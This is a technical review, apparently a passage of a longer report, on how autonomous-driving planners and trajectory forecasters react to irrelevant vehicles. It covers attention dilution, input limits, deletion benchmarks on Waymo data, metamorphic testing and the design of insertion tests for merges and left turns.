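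There is also evidence that dilution causes errors in language models. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that enlarging the differences between scores while the models were running substantially reduced their failures to retrieve information from texts longer than those in training. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames dilution when models fail to find the right document in a growing collection. One correction it studies multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. If such a correction left the weight at 0.80 with 5 distractors, it would raise the weight with 20 distractors from 0.50 to 0.89.

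These collections can contain thousands of documents, whereas a planner typically receives a few dozen road users. Dilution is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for crowded scenes, but a poor explanation for a large reaction to one added car.

### Attention weight and influence

The plan may stay the same even when irrelevant vehicles change the attention weights. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a network can learn to remove the contribution of items it should ignore. If the distractors' value vectors in the example above were all zero, the output would shrink from 0.80 to 0.50 times the relevant car's value vector but keep the same direction. Many networks then rescale the output to a standard size, which removes the difference.

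A distractor can also strongly affect the output while looking unimportant on a map of attention weights. Each of the 20 distractors has a weight of only 0.025, but one whose value vector is twenty times as long as the relevant car's would contribute as much to the output as that car.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested how well attention identifies the objects that influence a planner. They used *PlanT 2.0* in more than 80,000 simulated scenes from two CARLA towns. In each scene, they removed each object in turn and measured the change in planned speed and path. An object counted as relevant if its removal changed the speed by more than 2.0 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 m, whether or not the object should have influenced the planner.

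They then tried to find the same objects from attention alone. Their method ranks the objects by attention, finds the first object whose score exceeds the next one's by a chosen ratio, and labels that object and all those ranked above it as relevant. Recall is the share of relevant objects that the method finds, and precision is the share of its chosen objects that are relevant. The researchers compared three ways of combining attention across the network's layers, and none was best on both measures. The table gives their results for the simple sum across all layers.

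| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object chosen | Precision, two objects chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane per direction | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, one lane per direction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

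The recall figures use a ratio of 1.1 and the precision figures a ratio of 2.0, which maximized each measure, so no single setting achieves both columns. When two objects influenced the plan, attention identified about half of them. On straight roads, about three-quarters of the objects it identified had no influence above the threshold.

In one intersection scene, a car directly ahead of the ego was leaving the intersection while another car crossed the ego's path. The attention-based method chose the car ahead. Removing that car barely changed the plan, but removing the crossing car did change it. A tester who relied on attention would have reported a reaction to an irrelevant car and missed the reaction to the relevant one.

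Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the preference for the car ahead comes from the expert program that *PlanT 2.0* imitates, which sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the planner with a different expert. Their thresholds also count a car as irrelevant even if removing it changes the planned speed by 1.5 m/s, so some of the cars recorded as attention errors may have affected the plan. Removing one object at a time can also miss the joint influence of several objects.

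The study tests how well attention detects influence, but it does not count the planner's driving errors. It also does not vary the number of cars in a scene, so it cannot show whether dilution affects driving. Its results still give testers a good reason to compare plans instead of attention maps.

### Limits on the number of objects

Many object-level planners accept a fixed maximum number of road users, and the software discards the rest before the network runs. An added car can therefore push out a relevant one, as in the text-based planners described earlier. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a benchmark that compares object-level planners with camera-based ones, documents several such limits in its NAVSIM setup. Diffusion Planner receives up to 32 neighbours, PLUTO up to 48 road users, and a planner based on a language model up to 10.

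Planners that limit how many road users they consider often keep the nearest ones. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) encodes the 32 nearest to the ego vehicle, and *CoPlanner* (2025) encodes the 32 nearest within 100 m. In the simulator *SceneFactory* (2026), each policy receives the 24 nearest vehicles by straight-line distance, including those behind it. Straight-line distance does not account for lanes, direction of travel or whether two paths meet.

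Suppose the ego is waiting to turn left and its planner keeps only the 32 nearest road users. An oncoming car is 40 m away, and 31 pedestrians and vehicles are closer. At 50 km/h the car will arrive in 2.9 s, so an ego that needs 4 s to cross has to wait. The tester now adds a car 30 m from the ego, driving away on an arm that the ego does not use. The oncoming car is now the 33rd nearest, so the planner drops it from the input. If the planner then decides to turn, the added car has caused a dangerous error, even if the network would have ignored that car. The error comes from dropping a relevant car, so the remedy is a better selection rule.

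According to Guo and colleagues, SparseDrive's planner instead uses the 50 detections with the highest confidence. A parked car in plain view could therefore displace a half-hidden oncoming car, even if the parked car is further away.

The documented limits make displacement possible but do not show how often it changes a plan. Maps provide some indirect evidence. Diffusion Planner represents each lane by 20 points, so on a very long lane few fall near the ego. When *Bench2Drive-Plan* cropped the lanes around the ego before sampling, the planner's driving score rose from 37.80 to 58.78. Filling a fixed-size input with distant parts of the scene can therefore worsen driving, though the effect may differ between lanes and cars.

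### The order of the list

Adding a car can change every other car's position in the input list. This matters for *PlanT 2.0* because its network attaches a learned marker to each list position. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that a working planner changes its planned speed or path when the same objects are reordered, even with no car added.

If the software lists cars in order of distance, a distractor 35 m away moves every car beyond 35 m down one place. The effect could be larger in a network that reads the whole list as one long row of numbers, because it has separate weights for each place. Data for a relevant car beyond the distractor would then pass through weights learned for a different place.

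Some designs avoid this. *Cooperative Behavior Planning for Automated Driving using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) represents vehicles as points in a graph, and its outputs do not depend on their order. Vehicles that have no conflict with the others can form a separate part of the graph, so information about an irrelevant car may have no path to the ego vehicle. An added car could still have an effect, because each vehicle's input includes a measure of its distance to the nearest other vehicle. A car close by would change that measure even if its lane never meets the ego vehicle's.

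### More traffic than in training

A tester who adds many cars may create a scene with more traffic than any in the training data. Dilution is only one reason the policy might then behave differently. *SceneFactory* fills unused places in its vehicle list with zeros. If the last places were nearly always empty during training, the network has had little chance to learn how to respond to a car there.

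The direction of the error is hard to predict. A policy that associates dense traffic with caution might slow down too much, while the late pull-out in CARLA made *PlanT 2.0* plan to drive on at normal speed. But that example concerns unfamiliar timing, and the experiment with sets of up to 16 items did not involve driving, so the evidence that density itself causes errors is weaker than the evidence for learned associations.

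### Telling the causes apart

For an object-level planner, the easiest check is to shuffle the object list without adding a car. If the plan changes as much as it did in the insertion test, order alone is enough to explain the reaction. If the planner doesn't sort the list, the tester can also insert the added car at different positions and see whether the reaction changes.

Displacement is easy to detect if the tester records which objects remain after selection. If a relevant car has disappeared, the tester can repeat the test with fewer background cars, so that the relevant car and the distractor both fit. If the reaction then vanishes, the limit probably caused it. Autoware's version of Diffusion Planner has a setting that ignores all neighbours. With that setting on, an added car should have no effect through the list of neighbours, so any remaining difference needs another explanation,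 such as the random noise from which the planner starts.

Learned associations and dilution predict different patterns. An association should depend on what the added car is like and where it is. Dilution should depend mainly on how many cars there are, and it should weaken the response to a relevant car. The left turn separates the two fairly well:

- With no oncoming car, the ego should turn. If it waits because a car is driving away on another arm, dilution is an unlikely cause, since there is no relevant car whose weight could fall. A learned association is more likely.
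- With an oncoming car close by, the ego should wait. If it waits with 5 distractors but turns with 20, dilution is a candidate, provided that the oncoming car is still in the input.

The second pattern could also come from unfamiliar density. A tester with access to the network can enlarge the differences between attention scores, an intervention already used on language models. In the worked example, multiplying the scores by about 1.46 restores the relevant car's weight to 0.80. If this also restores the correct plan, dilution is the better explanation. The tester has to apply the same change to scenes without distractors, because sharper attention may alter the plan there too.

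Moving an irrelevant car instead of adding one keeps the number of cars constant. If the plan changes when the car moves from one harmless place to another, and the input still contains the same cars in the same order, neither density nor the object limit explains the change.

None of these tests shows how a policy acquired an association. Researchers have to examine the training data or retrain the policy on different data to learn that. Camera-based planners are also harder to diagnose because they take in images rather than a list of cars that a tester could shuffle. The tester needs access to the planner's internal detections to find out whether an added car displaced another one or changed the plan in some other way.

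## What deleting irrelevant agents from recorded traffic has shown

Most measurements of how learned models react to irrelevant road users come from deletion tests, which remove road users from a recorded scene and compare the model's outputs with and without them. Deletion is easier than insertion because the tester doesn't have to invent any motion and can use human labels of the recorded road users. Nearly all the models tested are motion forecasters. Applying the results to planners and distractor vehicles therefore requires inferring from deletion to insertion and from forecasting to driving.

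### Four kinds of deletion

Roelofs and colleagues gave their three forecasters about one second of recorded Waymo traffic and had them predict the recording car's next eight seconds. They then repeated the forecasts with some road users deleted, in four ways:

- all non-causal road users, meaning those that no labeller had marked as influencing the driver
- a random selection of non-causal road users, equal in number to the causal ones
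- all stationary road users (those that moved less than 0.1 m), causal or not
- all causal road users

The equal-number deletion is needed because non-causal road users outnumber causal ones by about seven to one. Without it, comparing non-causal with causal deletions would also mean comparing large deletions with small ones.

For each scene i, the researchers took the absolute change in minADE, and then averaged over all n scenes:

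$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\text{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}} - \text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\right|$$

The absolute value matters because deleting all non-causal road users reduced MultiPath++'s error in 43% of scenes. These reductions offset much of the increase in other scenes, so the average error rose by only 0.019 m, from 0.376 to 0.395 m, even though the average absolute change in error per scene was 0.141 m.

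The table gives the original error and the average shift per scene, in metres. The last three rows show versions trained to predict both the recording car and other road users. A joint model predicts everyone's paths together, and a marginal model predicts each path separately.

| Forecaster | Original minADE | All non-causal deleted | Equal number of non-causal deleted | Stationary deleted | Causal deleted |
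|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.141 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.153 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.101 | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.122 |
| MultiPath++, all road users | 0.900 | 0.226 | 0.103 | 0.161 | 0.231 |
| SceneTransformer, all, marginal | 0.305 | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.091 |
| SceneTransformer, all, joint | 0.493 | 0.170 | 0.051 | 0.118 | 0.207 |
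| Average | | 0.131 | 0.051 | 0.089 | 0.145 |

Deleting all non-causal road users shifted the error by 25–38% of its original value, depending on the model. The average shift was 0.131 m, close to the 0.145 m for causal road users. But with equal numbers deleted, removing causal road users had nearly three times the effect, so the forecasters were more sensitive to them than to non-causal ones.

Even so, the causal column is a poor measure of how well the models respond to relevant road users. minADE still compares the forecast with the recorded path, even though the driver might have driven differently without those road users. If a forecaster correctly predicts that the car would have gone faster on the emptier road, its error rises.

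The shifts also understate how far the forecasts moved, because a predicted path can move without changing its distance from the recorded one.

### The long tail

In most scenes, deleting non-causal road users changed the error by no more than 0.1 m, which would hardly matter in a merge. But in a small share of scenes, the change exceeded 1 m and sometimes reached 8 m.

Roelofs and colleagues looked at some of the worst cases. In one, deleting the non-causal road users made several of MultiPath++'s predictions turn right in the middle of a straight road. In another, SceneTransformer no longer predicted the right turn the driver made. In a third, a forecaster predicted that the car would slow down even though the road was emptier.

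The shifts were larger when the researchers deleted a larger share of the road users and when the recording car was driving faster. The effect of speed is partly expected, because the error is measured in metres and a faster car covers more ground in eight seconds. Shifts were usually smaller when all the deleted road users were far away, but this pattern was much noisier for SceneTransformer. The researchers suspect that its coordinate system is the cause, because it gives distant road users large coordinate values. If they are right, a car far behind the ego could affect such a model more than its distance suggests.

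### Possible explanations

Roelofs and colleagues offer four hypotheses, with some initial evidence for each.

The forecasters may have overfitted, for example by learning to use the number of cars in a distant car park. When the researchers trained MultiPath++ far past the point where its error on new scenes began to rise, it became more sensitive to deletion. The unnecessary slowing described above came from this overtrained version.

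A scene without its non-causal road users may also be unlike anything in the training data. This fits the finding that larger deletions caused larger shifts.

All the models received a detailed map, but they may have learned to rely on other road users instead, since a row of parked cars also shows where the road runs. The evidence for this is that some predictions broke the rules of the road after agents were deleted, like the right turns from a straight road.

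The last hypothesis is that deleting agents changes which directions a forecaster's six predictions cover. Several of the six may go in the same direction at different speeds, which leaves fewer to cover other directions. If the driver turned right and none of the predictions turns right after the deletion, minADE jumps. Some of the tail may therefore come from scoring the best of six predictions. A planner that outputs a single path has no such set, but it could also switch from one manoeuvre to another.

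### Training with road users dropped

If unfamiliar scenes are part of the problem, training on scenes with fewer road users should help. Roelofs and colleagues tested this by randomly dropping road users during training, each with a probability of 0.1. When they applied this to all road users whose paths the model did not have to predict, the average shift of MultiPath++ (the version trained on all road users) fell from 0.226 to 0.209 m, but its error rose from 0.900 to 0.948 m. Dropping only stationary road users lowered both, the shift to 0.183 m and the error to 0.819 m.

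They also added about 30,000 labelled scenes to the training data, using the human labels to drop only non-causal road users from them. This reduced the shift from 0.150 to 0.138 m, but only from 38% to 37% of the model's error, because the error fell too. Increasing the training set from 10% to 100% of its full size had a larger effect, reducing the shift from 0.448 to 0.226 m and from 37% to 25% of the error.

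Training a model on scenes with some road users removed exposes it to sparser traffic, which deletion tests also use. Better results on those tests therefore don't show that the model would handle an added car better.

### Later forecasters

Newer models are less sensitive, but the comparison is loose because the studies trained and scored their models differently. In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) repeated the deletion of all non-causal road users with the MTR forecaster and measured shifts of 19.5–21.5%. They then built a model with an extra network that estimates which road users influence each other and suppresses information from the rest. When the model kept 20% of the possible links between road users, the shift was about 16%, and with 4% it was about 10%. Keeping fewer links also reduced accuracy. When the models predicted only the recording car, the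 error was 0.339 m for MTR, 0.362 m with 20% of the links and 0.389 m with 4%.

Ahmadi and colleagues note that a model with no links would be perfectly robust because it would ignore all other road users. Wayformer's good result may partly reflect a milder tendency to ignore them. On a measure that directly compares predictions before and after deletion, Wayformer's predictions changed the least of any model's when Roelofs and colleagues deleted non-causal road users, but also when they deleted causal ones. A weak reaction to irrelevant road users is desirable only if the model still reacts to relevant ones.

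*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) reports a much clearer separation between the effects of deleting causal and non-causal road users. Deleting non-causal road users shifted the error by 12.7% for the forecaster MTR and 17.0% for EDA, a similar model, while deleting causal ones shifted it by 61.7% and 72.7%.

They also used Shapley values to estimate how much each road user helped or harmed the forecast. This value is the average change in the score when the model is given that road user, across many combinations of the others. On the nuScenes dataset, the forecaster QEANet had an error of 1.05 m with all road users, 1.12 m with none, and 0.96 m with only the helpful ones. So the harmful road users cancelled more than half of the benefit of the helpful ones.

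Part of that result comes from hindsight, because the researchers needed the recorded future to identify which road users happened to improve the score. The effect was also tiny for MTR on Waymo data, where the error was 0.700 m with all road users, 0.695 m with only the helpful ones, and 0.893 m with none.

Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times from different random starting points. For each trained copy, the same road users helped from run to run, but which road users helped differed between the five copies almost as much as chance would predict. A reaction to a particular irrelevant car may therefore be specific to one trained copy rather than a result of the design, so a tester who wants to compare designs should test several copies of each.

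### The objection that models are already partly resilient

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that the benchmark of Roelofs and colleagues makes forecasters look worse than they are. An earlier workshop version, *Learning Causally-Aware Representations of Multi-Agent Interactions*, more bluntly "cast doubt on the notion of non-causal robustness" that the benchmark uses.

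They complain that the human labels miss indirect influence. They also complain that labellers judged road users one by one, whereas the test deletes them in groups, and a group can matter even if no single member does. In their simulation, the tested pedestrian often changed course when they removed more than two neighbours together, even though removing any one of them alone had no effect.

The complaint about groups is weaker than it sounds. The simulation tested neighbours by removing them one at a time, which misses two people blocking the same path, because removing either one leaves the path blocked. A human labeller would probably mark both.

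To get reliable labels, Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of 8 to 18 pedestrians with a program that steers them around each other. They reran each scene with one pedestrian removed and measured how far the tested pedestrian's path moved. This distance is the removed neighbour's true effect, E. A neighbour was non-causal if E was below 0.02 and causal if E was above 0.1. A causal neighbour was direct if the tested pedestrian could see it at some point, and indirect if not.

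They then removed the same neighbour from a forecaster's input and measured how far the forecast moved, Ê. The causal error is the average of |Ê − E|. If removing someone moves the real path by 0.5 and the forecast by 0.1, the error is 0.4. The six forecasters had these errors:

| Type of neighbour | Causal error |
|---|---|
| Non-causal | 0.024–0.049 |
| Direct | 0.33–0.72 |
| Indirect | 0.35–0.72 |

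Rahimi and colleagues conclude that forecasters are already partly robust to irrelevant neighbours, and that their main weakness is underestimating the effects of relevant ones, especially indirect ones. All six models had higher errors for indirect neighbours than for direct ones, but the difference was never more than 0.09. The difference in error between causal and non-causal neighbours is far larger, though part of it follows from the definitions, since a non-causal neighbour's true effect is below 0.02, which leaves little to misjudge.

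A forecaster that ignored everyone would score below 0.02 for non-causal neighbours, and all six forecasters did worse. Their errors for a single irrelevant pedestrian amount to 8–18% of their overall forecasting error. In the equal-number deletion on Waymo data, the shifts were 8–16% of the original error. These are different quantities, so the comparison is rough, but the studies seem to differ less in the size of the reaction they found than in whether they call it small.

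The simulation also has limits as evidence about driving. It contains only pedestrians, each with a 210° field of view, so someone directly behind a pedestrian has no direct influence on them. It therefore cannot show how a forecaster treats a car behind the one it has to yield to. It is more informative about a car like A, which is ahead of the lead car in the merge. A model that underestimates indirect influence would barely react when a tester adds A, which would look like good performance, but the model might then fail to anticipate that the lead car will brake.

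Rahimi and colleagues also tested the training method that drops non-causal neighbours, on a mixture of simulated and real data. Dropping them barely changed the average error, which was 0.508 m with dropping and 0.507 m without on real pedestrians, and 0.569 m and 0.567 m on basketball players. Their own method trains the network so that removing a neighbour changes its internal description of the scene more when the neighbour's true effect is larger. It lowered the error to 0.494 m on pedestrians and 0.544 m on basketball players. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't contradict the drop in sensitivity on Waymo data.

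### A benchmark with crowded scenes

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) combines deletion with a change of scenes between training and testing. Its BackgroundAgents benchmark takes the 15% of Waymo scenes with the most non-causal road users, deletes the non-causal road users, and tests forecasters on the edited scenes. The forecasters train on the remaining scenes, with no road users deleted. The table shows the error at the last time step for the best of six predictions.

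| Forecaster | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes after deletion | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.63 m | 3.34 m | 0.72 m (27%) |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 m | 5.45 m | 1.03 m (23%) |
| Wayformer | 2.43 m | 2.94 m | 0.52 m (21%) |
| MTR | 3.24 m | 3.93 m | 0.69 m (21%) |
| Baseline without map or other road users | 11.36 m | 12.76 m | 1.39 m (12%) |

The baseline receives only the recording car's own past path, so deleting other road users cannot affect it. Its error still rose by 12%, so the crowded scenes must be harder to predict for some other reason. When Navarro and colleagues split the scenes at random instead, no model's error changed by more than about 1.3%.

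If the harder scenes also raised the other models' errors by 12%, the deletion would account for a further rise of roughly 8–13%. But the harder scenes may not raise every model's error by the same percentage, and the baseline's error rose more in metres than any other model's. Testing the trained forecasters on the same crowded scenes without deleting any agents would separate the effect of the deletion from that of the harder scenes.

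The irrelevant road users are no longer in the input after the deletion, so the result provides little evidence about how forecasters handle crowded scenes. An appendix to the paper nevertheless describes the benchmark as a test on scenes full of irrelevant road users.

### From deletion to insertion

If two scenes are identical except that one contains car B, the policy's output differs between them by the same amount whether the tester deleted B from one or inserted it into the other. Deletion and insertion studies differ in which pairs of scenes they examine.

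Deleting road users differs from adding them mainly in its effect on density. Deleting all non-causal road users removes most of a typical scene and leaves an unusually empty one. Adding a distractor makes the scene denser, which may bring a sparse scene closer to the training data. Some causes of a reaction also apply to only one of the two changes. An added car can push a relevant one out of a list of limited length, whereas a deletion only frees places. In the attention example from the previous section, the relevant car's weight is 0.80 with five distractors. Deleting all five raises it to 1, and adding five more lowers it to 0.67. A model could therefore handle deletions well and additions badly, or the reverse.

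The road users also differ. Many of those deleted from the Waymo scenes were parked cars or people on the pavement, and deleting only stationary road users shifted the error by 0.089 m. Parked cars can show where the road runs, so deleting them may remove information that a forecaster uses. A moving car behind the follower in a merge gives much less of that information, and adding the car doesn't remove any.

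Deletion results also don't show what happens when a tester adds several cars that would each have no effect alone. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) calls a planner insertion-stable if adding a group of objects never changes its action when none of them would change it alone. A simple controller that brakes for whichever object requires the most braking is insertion-stable, because its action depends only on that object. A network that averages over all objects may not be, so a tester has to check groups of distractors as well as single ones.

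An early study, *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), added random agents from another scene, or from another moment of the same scene, and measured how much they contributed to a forecast. In a robust model, that contribution should be near zero. According to Jost and colleagues, the random agents scored almost the same as real neighbours. But on the common datasets, including nuScenes, the models of the time hardly used real neighbours, so the similar scores reflect how little the models used any other agent, real or random. The same kinds of model did use other players' movements when Makansi and colleagues trained them on basketball data.

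### From forecasting error to driving

In a self-driving car, a forecaster usually predicts what other road users will do, and a separate planner decides how the car should respond. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) connected several forecasters to two planners and tested them in a simulator built on recorded traffic. More accurate forecasts did not always lead to better driving. In some cases, a model with up to 86% fewer parameters drove as well as the full version or better. According to the paper, only 8 cm of error separates the top 20 forecasters in Waymo's public ranking. If gains of that size do not reliably improve driving, an average shift of 13 cm after a deletion does not by itself show that driving would get worse.

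These deletion tests are also open-loop. In a moving car the forecaster runs repeatedly, and Bouzidi and colleagues found that consistency between successive forecasts also matters for driving. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) attributes most of the mismatch between forecast accuracy and driving performance to a "dynamics gap", meaning that once a car acts on its forecasts, the road users around it behave differently from those in the dataset.

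The choice of planner can hide or amplify a reaction. One of the planners in *Closing the Loop* uses only the most probable path of each road user, while the other prepares for several. Suppose a forecaster gives the follower F a 60% chance of keeping its speed and a 40% chance of slowing down for the merging ego. Adding a distractor swaps the two probabilities but leaves the predicted paths unchanged, so minADE does not change. The planner that uses only the most probable path may now merge ahead of F instead of yielding, while the one that prepares for both possibilities may start the manoeuvre in the same way as before.

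## How to build an insertion test for merges and intersections

Few researchers have added irrelevant vehicles to a scene to check that the driving policy's behavior stays the same. An engineer who wants such a test has to assemble it from methods built for related purposes.

### Metamorphic testing

A tester cannot mark a merge plan by comparing it with the correct one, because several plans may be acceptable and nobody has written them down. Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking a relation between two runs. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, explain it with a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know sin(x) can still check that the program gives the same result for x and for x + 2π. If the results differ, the program has a fault. In general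 form, a relation is

$$ir(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow or(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

Here *x₁* and *x₂* are the two inputs and *f* is the system under test. The input relation *ir* describes how the inputs differ, and the output relation *or* describes what should then hold for the outputs. In an insertion test, *ir* requires the second scene to be the first plus a car that meets the conditions for irrelevance, and *or* requires the plan to stay the same within a tolerance.

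Yousefizadeh and colleagues applied 11 relations to InterFuser, a driving system for CARLA that combines camera images with laser scans. Six of them, which they group as "actor invariance", concern an ego vehicle trying to avoid an obstacle. The ego's steering should not change when the tester alters the ego's speed, size or position or the obstacle's size or speed, or adds other road users.

The relation about added road users is similar to a distractor test but looser. It does not require the added road users to be irrelevant, so an ego vehicle would fail for steering differently when a new car occupies its escape route. It also checks only steering, so an ego vehicle that brakes for no reason would pass.

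The study does not establish how often InterFuser reacts to added road users. The researchers compared the original system with a retrained version and searched for scenes in which the two broke a relation to different degrees. Their search generally found more such scenes than random sampling did, including for the invariance relations. But they report the six invariance relations as one group, and a single test could combine several changes.

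The other five relations expect the ego to slow down, for example when the tester adds a car or a pedestrian in front of it. In one test, the researchers put a pedestrian on a crossing and changed the weather to rain. The original InterFuser stopped, while the retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian.

A tester needs both invariance relations and relations that expect the policy to slow down for an added car or pedestrian to find out whether it can tell relevant vehicles from irrelevant ones. A policy that never moves satisfies every invariance relation, and a policy that slows down for every added object satisfies every relation of the second kind.

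### Needless stops in hand-written planners

Like learned policies, planners with hand-written decision rules can react needlessly. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, built a tool called PlanFuzz and used it on two versions of Apollo and one of Autoware, both open-source driving systems with planners of this kind.

PlanFuzz relies on planning invariants, each of which specifies a driving situation, limits on the objects that the tool may add, and a decision that the added objects should not change. For example, a planner that is following a lane should not stop because of stationary objects outside the lane. The tool may also add vehicles if they follow the ego vehicle or show no intention of moving towards it or into its planned lanes.

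PlanFuzz found nine faults, seven of which could stop the car permanently. In one, Apollo kept a margin of 0.4 m from every stationary obstacle. When two cardboard boxes sat just outside a 2.7 m lane, one on each side, the planner calculated that only 1.9 m was usable. The car needed 2.11 m, so the planner treated the empty lane as blocked. Autoware had a similar fault with a margin of 1.2 m. In simulation, it stopped about 10 m before the boxes and had not moved half an hour later.

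Parked bicycles had the same effect at a stop sign. Apollo treated a bicycle within 5 m of certain lanes as a road user waiting for its turn. A time limit eventually let the ego vehicle proceed when there was one bicycle, but the limit no longer applied when there were two, so the ego vehicle waited forever.

Two of the faults involved moving cars. Apollo's ego gave up a lane change to the left when a car followed it near the left edge of the lane, but changed lanes normally when the same car kept to the right side. Autoware braked sharply for cars that stayed in the lanes on either side.

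Programmers can trace such faults to a line of code, which is rarely possible with a neural network. The faults may still matter for learned policies, because many imitate a hand-written expert program and could copy its excessive caution.

*Too Afraid to Drive* also shows why the output relation needs precise wording. Under its rules, a pedestrian standing off the road should not make the planner stop. One of the slowing relations used on InterFuser requires the ego to slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. An ego that slows a little and drives on satisfies both but would fail a test that requires an identical speed.

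### Choosing the base scenes

The base scene is the scene without the added car. The policy should drive it correctly on every run before the tester adds the car.

Scenes in which a planner scores badly are often unsuitable for an insertion test. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, examined 51 scenes in which a leading rule-based planner had scored below 60% on nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark built on recorded drives. In 20 of them, the simulation was at fault because the ego started off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In eight more, simulated cars behaved dangerously, for instance by running a red light.

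Merges that start too late are also unsuitable, because they can leave the car with no correct manoeuvre for a distractor to disrupt. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) tested a driving system that predicts the outcome of each available action before choosing one. In eight of the system's 12 collisions in simulated merges, a car was trapped near the end of the ramp, where every option had looked dangerous for several steps.

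Some base scenes should have only one sensible choice. If the ego is about to merge at nearly the same speed as the follower F, and F is 100 m behind, the ego should merge ahead of F. If F is alongside, the ego should yield. If the inserted vehicle changes the ego's decision in either scene, that is strong evidence of a fault, but only a large reaction will change the decision.

Scenes near the decision boundary reveal smaller reactions. The tester can find these scenes by moving F in steps of 5 m and recording where the policy's choice changes. Suppose that, without an added car, the policy yields when F is 40 m behind and merges ahead when F is 45 m behind. The tester then repeats the series with car B added behind F, moving B along with F. If the change now comes between 55 and 60 m, B has moved the boundary by 15 m. This is more informative than a single flip because it shows the size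 and direction of the reaction. The shift doesn't prove that the policy drove badly, since both choices may be acceptable near the boundary. B must leave a usable gap behind F, because the ego may well yield in these scenes.

### Where to put the added car

The table applies the earlier conditions for irrelevance to the places where a tester is most likely to add a car.

| Scene | Place | Condition that keeps the car irrelevant | Example |
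|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Behind F | Every gap the ego may use stays long enough until the end of the run | 6 s behind F and no faster, when the ego needs 4 s |
| Merge | Beyond the lead car L | L's motion hardly changes | 200 m ahead of L and 5 m/s faster |
| Merge | Behind the ego on the ramp | The car can stop comfortably even if the ego brakes to a standstill | 80 m behind, both at 20 m/s |
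| Merge | Opposite carriageway | A barrier separates it from the main road | Any lane beyond the barrier |
| Left turn | Behind the oncoming car | The gap between the two is long enough for the turn, or the ego can safely finish before the first arrives | 6 s behind the first, when the ego needs 4 s |
| Left turn | Behind the waiting ego | The car has already stopped | Stationary, 5 m behind |
| Left turn | An arm the ego does not use | It drives away from the junction, and no car that the ego has to watch is following it | Driving away on the road to the right |
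| Left turn | Exit road | The whole ego still fits beyond the oncoming lane, and the queue moves no more slowly | At the end of a queue, leaving 13 m when the ego needs 7 m |

The main road's left lane is missing from the table because F's driver may want to move there to make room for the ego.

The example for a car beyond L is stricter than the earlier half-metre calculation because closed-loop runs last longer. Each run takes 15 s in the nuPlan tests described in *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025). If the added car drives 200 m ahead of L at the same speed, and its small effect on L stays constant, L ends up about 6.6 m further back after 15 s. If the added car drives 5 m/s faster than L, the same car-following formula puts L about 5 cm further back.

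The 80 m on the ramp comes from stopping distances. An ego that brakes from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² stops after 50 m. A driver behind it who reacts one second later and brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, so the gap has to be at least 70 m.

For some policies, a car far enough away to be irrelevant is too far away to be in the input. The car in the ramp example is beyond *PlanT 2.0*'s rear limit of 50 m. Slowing the scene to 10 m/s shrinks the required gap to 22.5 m, so a car 30 m behind is both irrelevant and in range. This helps less with B, which is behind a car that is itself behind the ego. The left turn is easier because the oncoming cars approach from ahead, where the planner's range is longer.

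### Varying one property at a time

Once the basic test works, the tester can vary the number, distance, speed and type of the added cars, changing one property at a time to tell which one the policy reacts to. Each new version of the test has to meet the condition in the table.

The opposite carriageway is the best place to vary the number of inserted cars, because many fit there without closing a gap. Hallgarten and colleagues built the interPlan benchmark from nuPlan scenes, and its density levels are a convenient scale. The maximum spacing between cars in each lane is 100, 50 or 33 m, which gives at least 3, 6 or 9 cars per lane on a 300 m stretch.

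interPlan itself is not a distractor test. Its cars surround the ego, which has to change lanes between them. Hagedorn and colleagues ran these scenes with learned traffic, and a planner called PlanCNN scored 56 at low density, 12 at medium and 0 at high. Such a fall could look like distraction, but the added cars also close the gaps that the ego needs. If the same planner got worse as traffic on the opposite carriageway increased, closing gaps could not be the reason.

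Changing a car's distance can also change its place in the input list, so the tester should record both distance and place. When varying speed, the tester has to check the gaps at both the start and the end of the run.

Trucks are longer than cars, so replacing a car with a truck can change the gaps between vehicles. If a truck replaces B, its front bumper should be where B's was, so that the gap behind F keeps its length. If a truck replaces the vehicle beyond L, its rear bumper should be where that vehicle's was.

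Apollo's abandoned lane change is a reason to vary the car's position within its lane too. Some combinations of objects are also worth testing, because some faults occur only with two objects, like the pair of bicycles at the stop sign.

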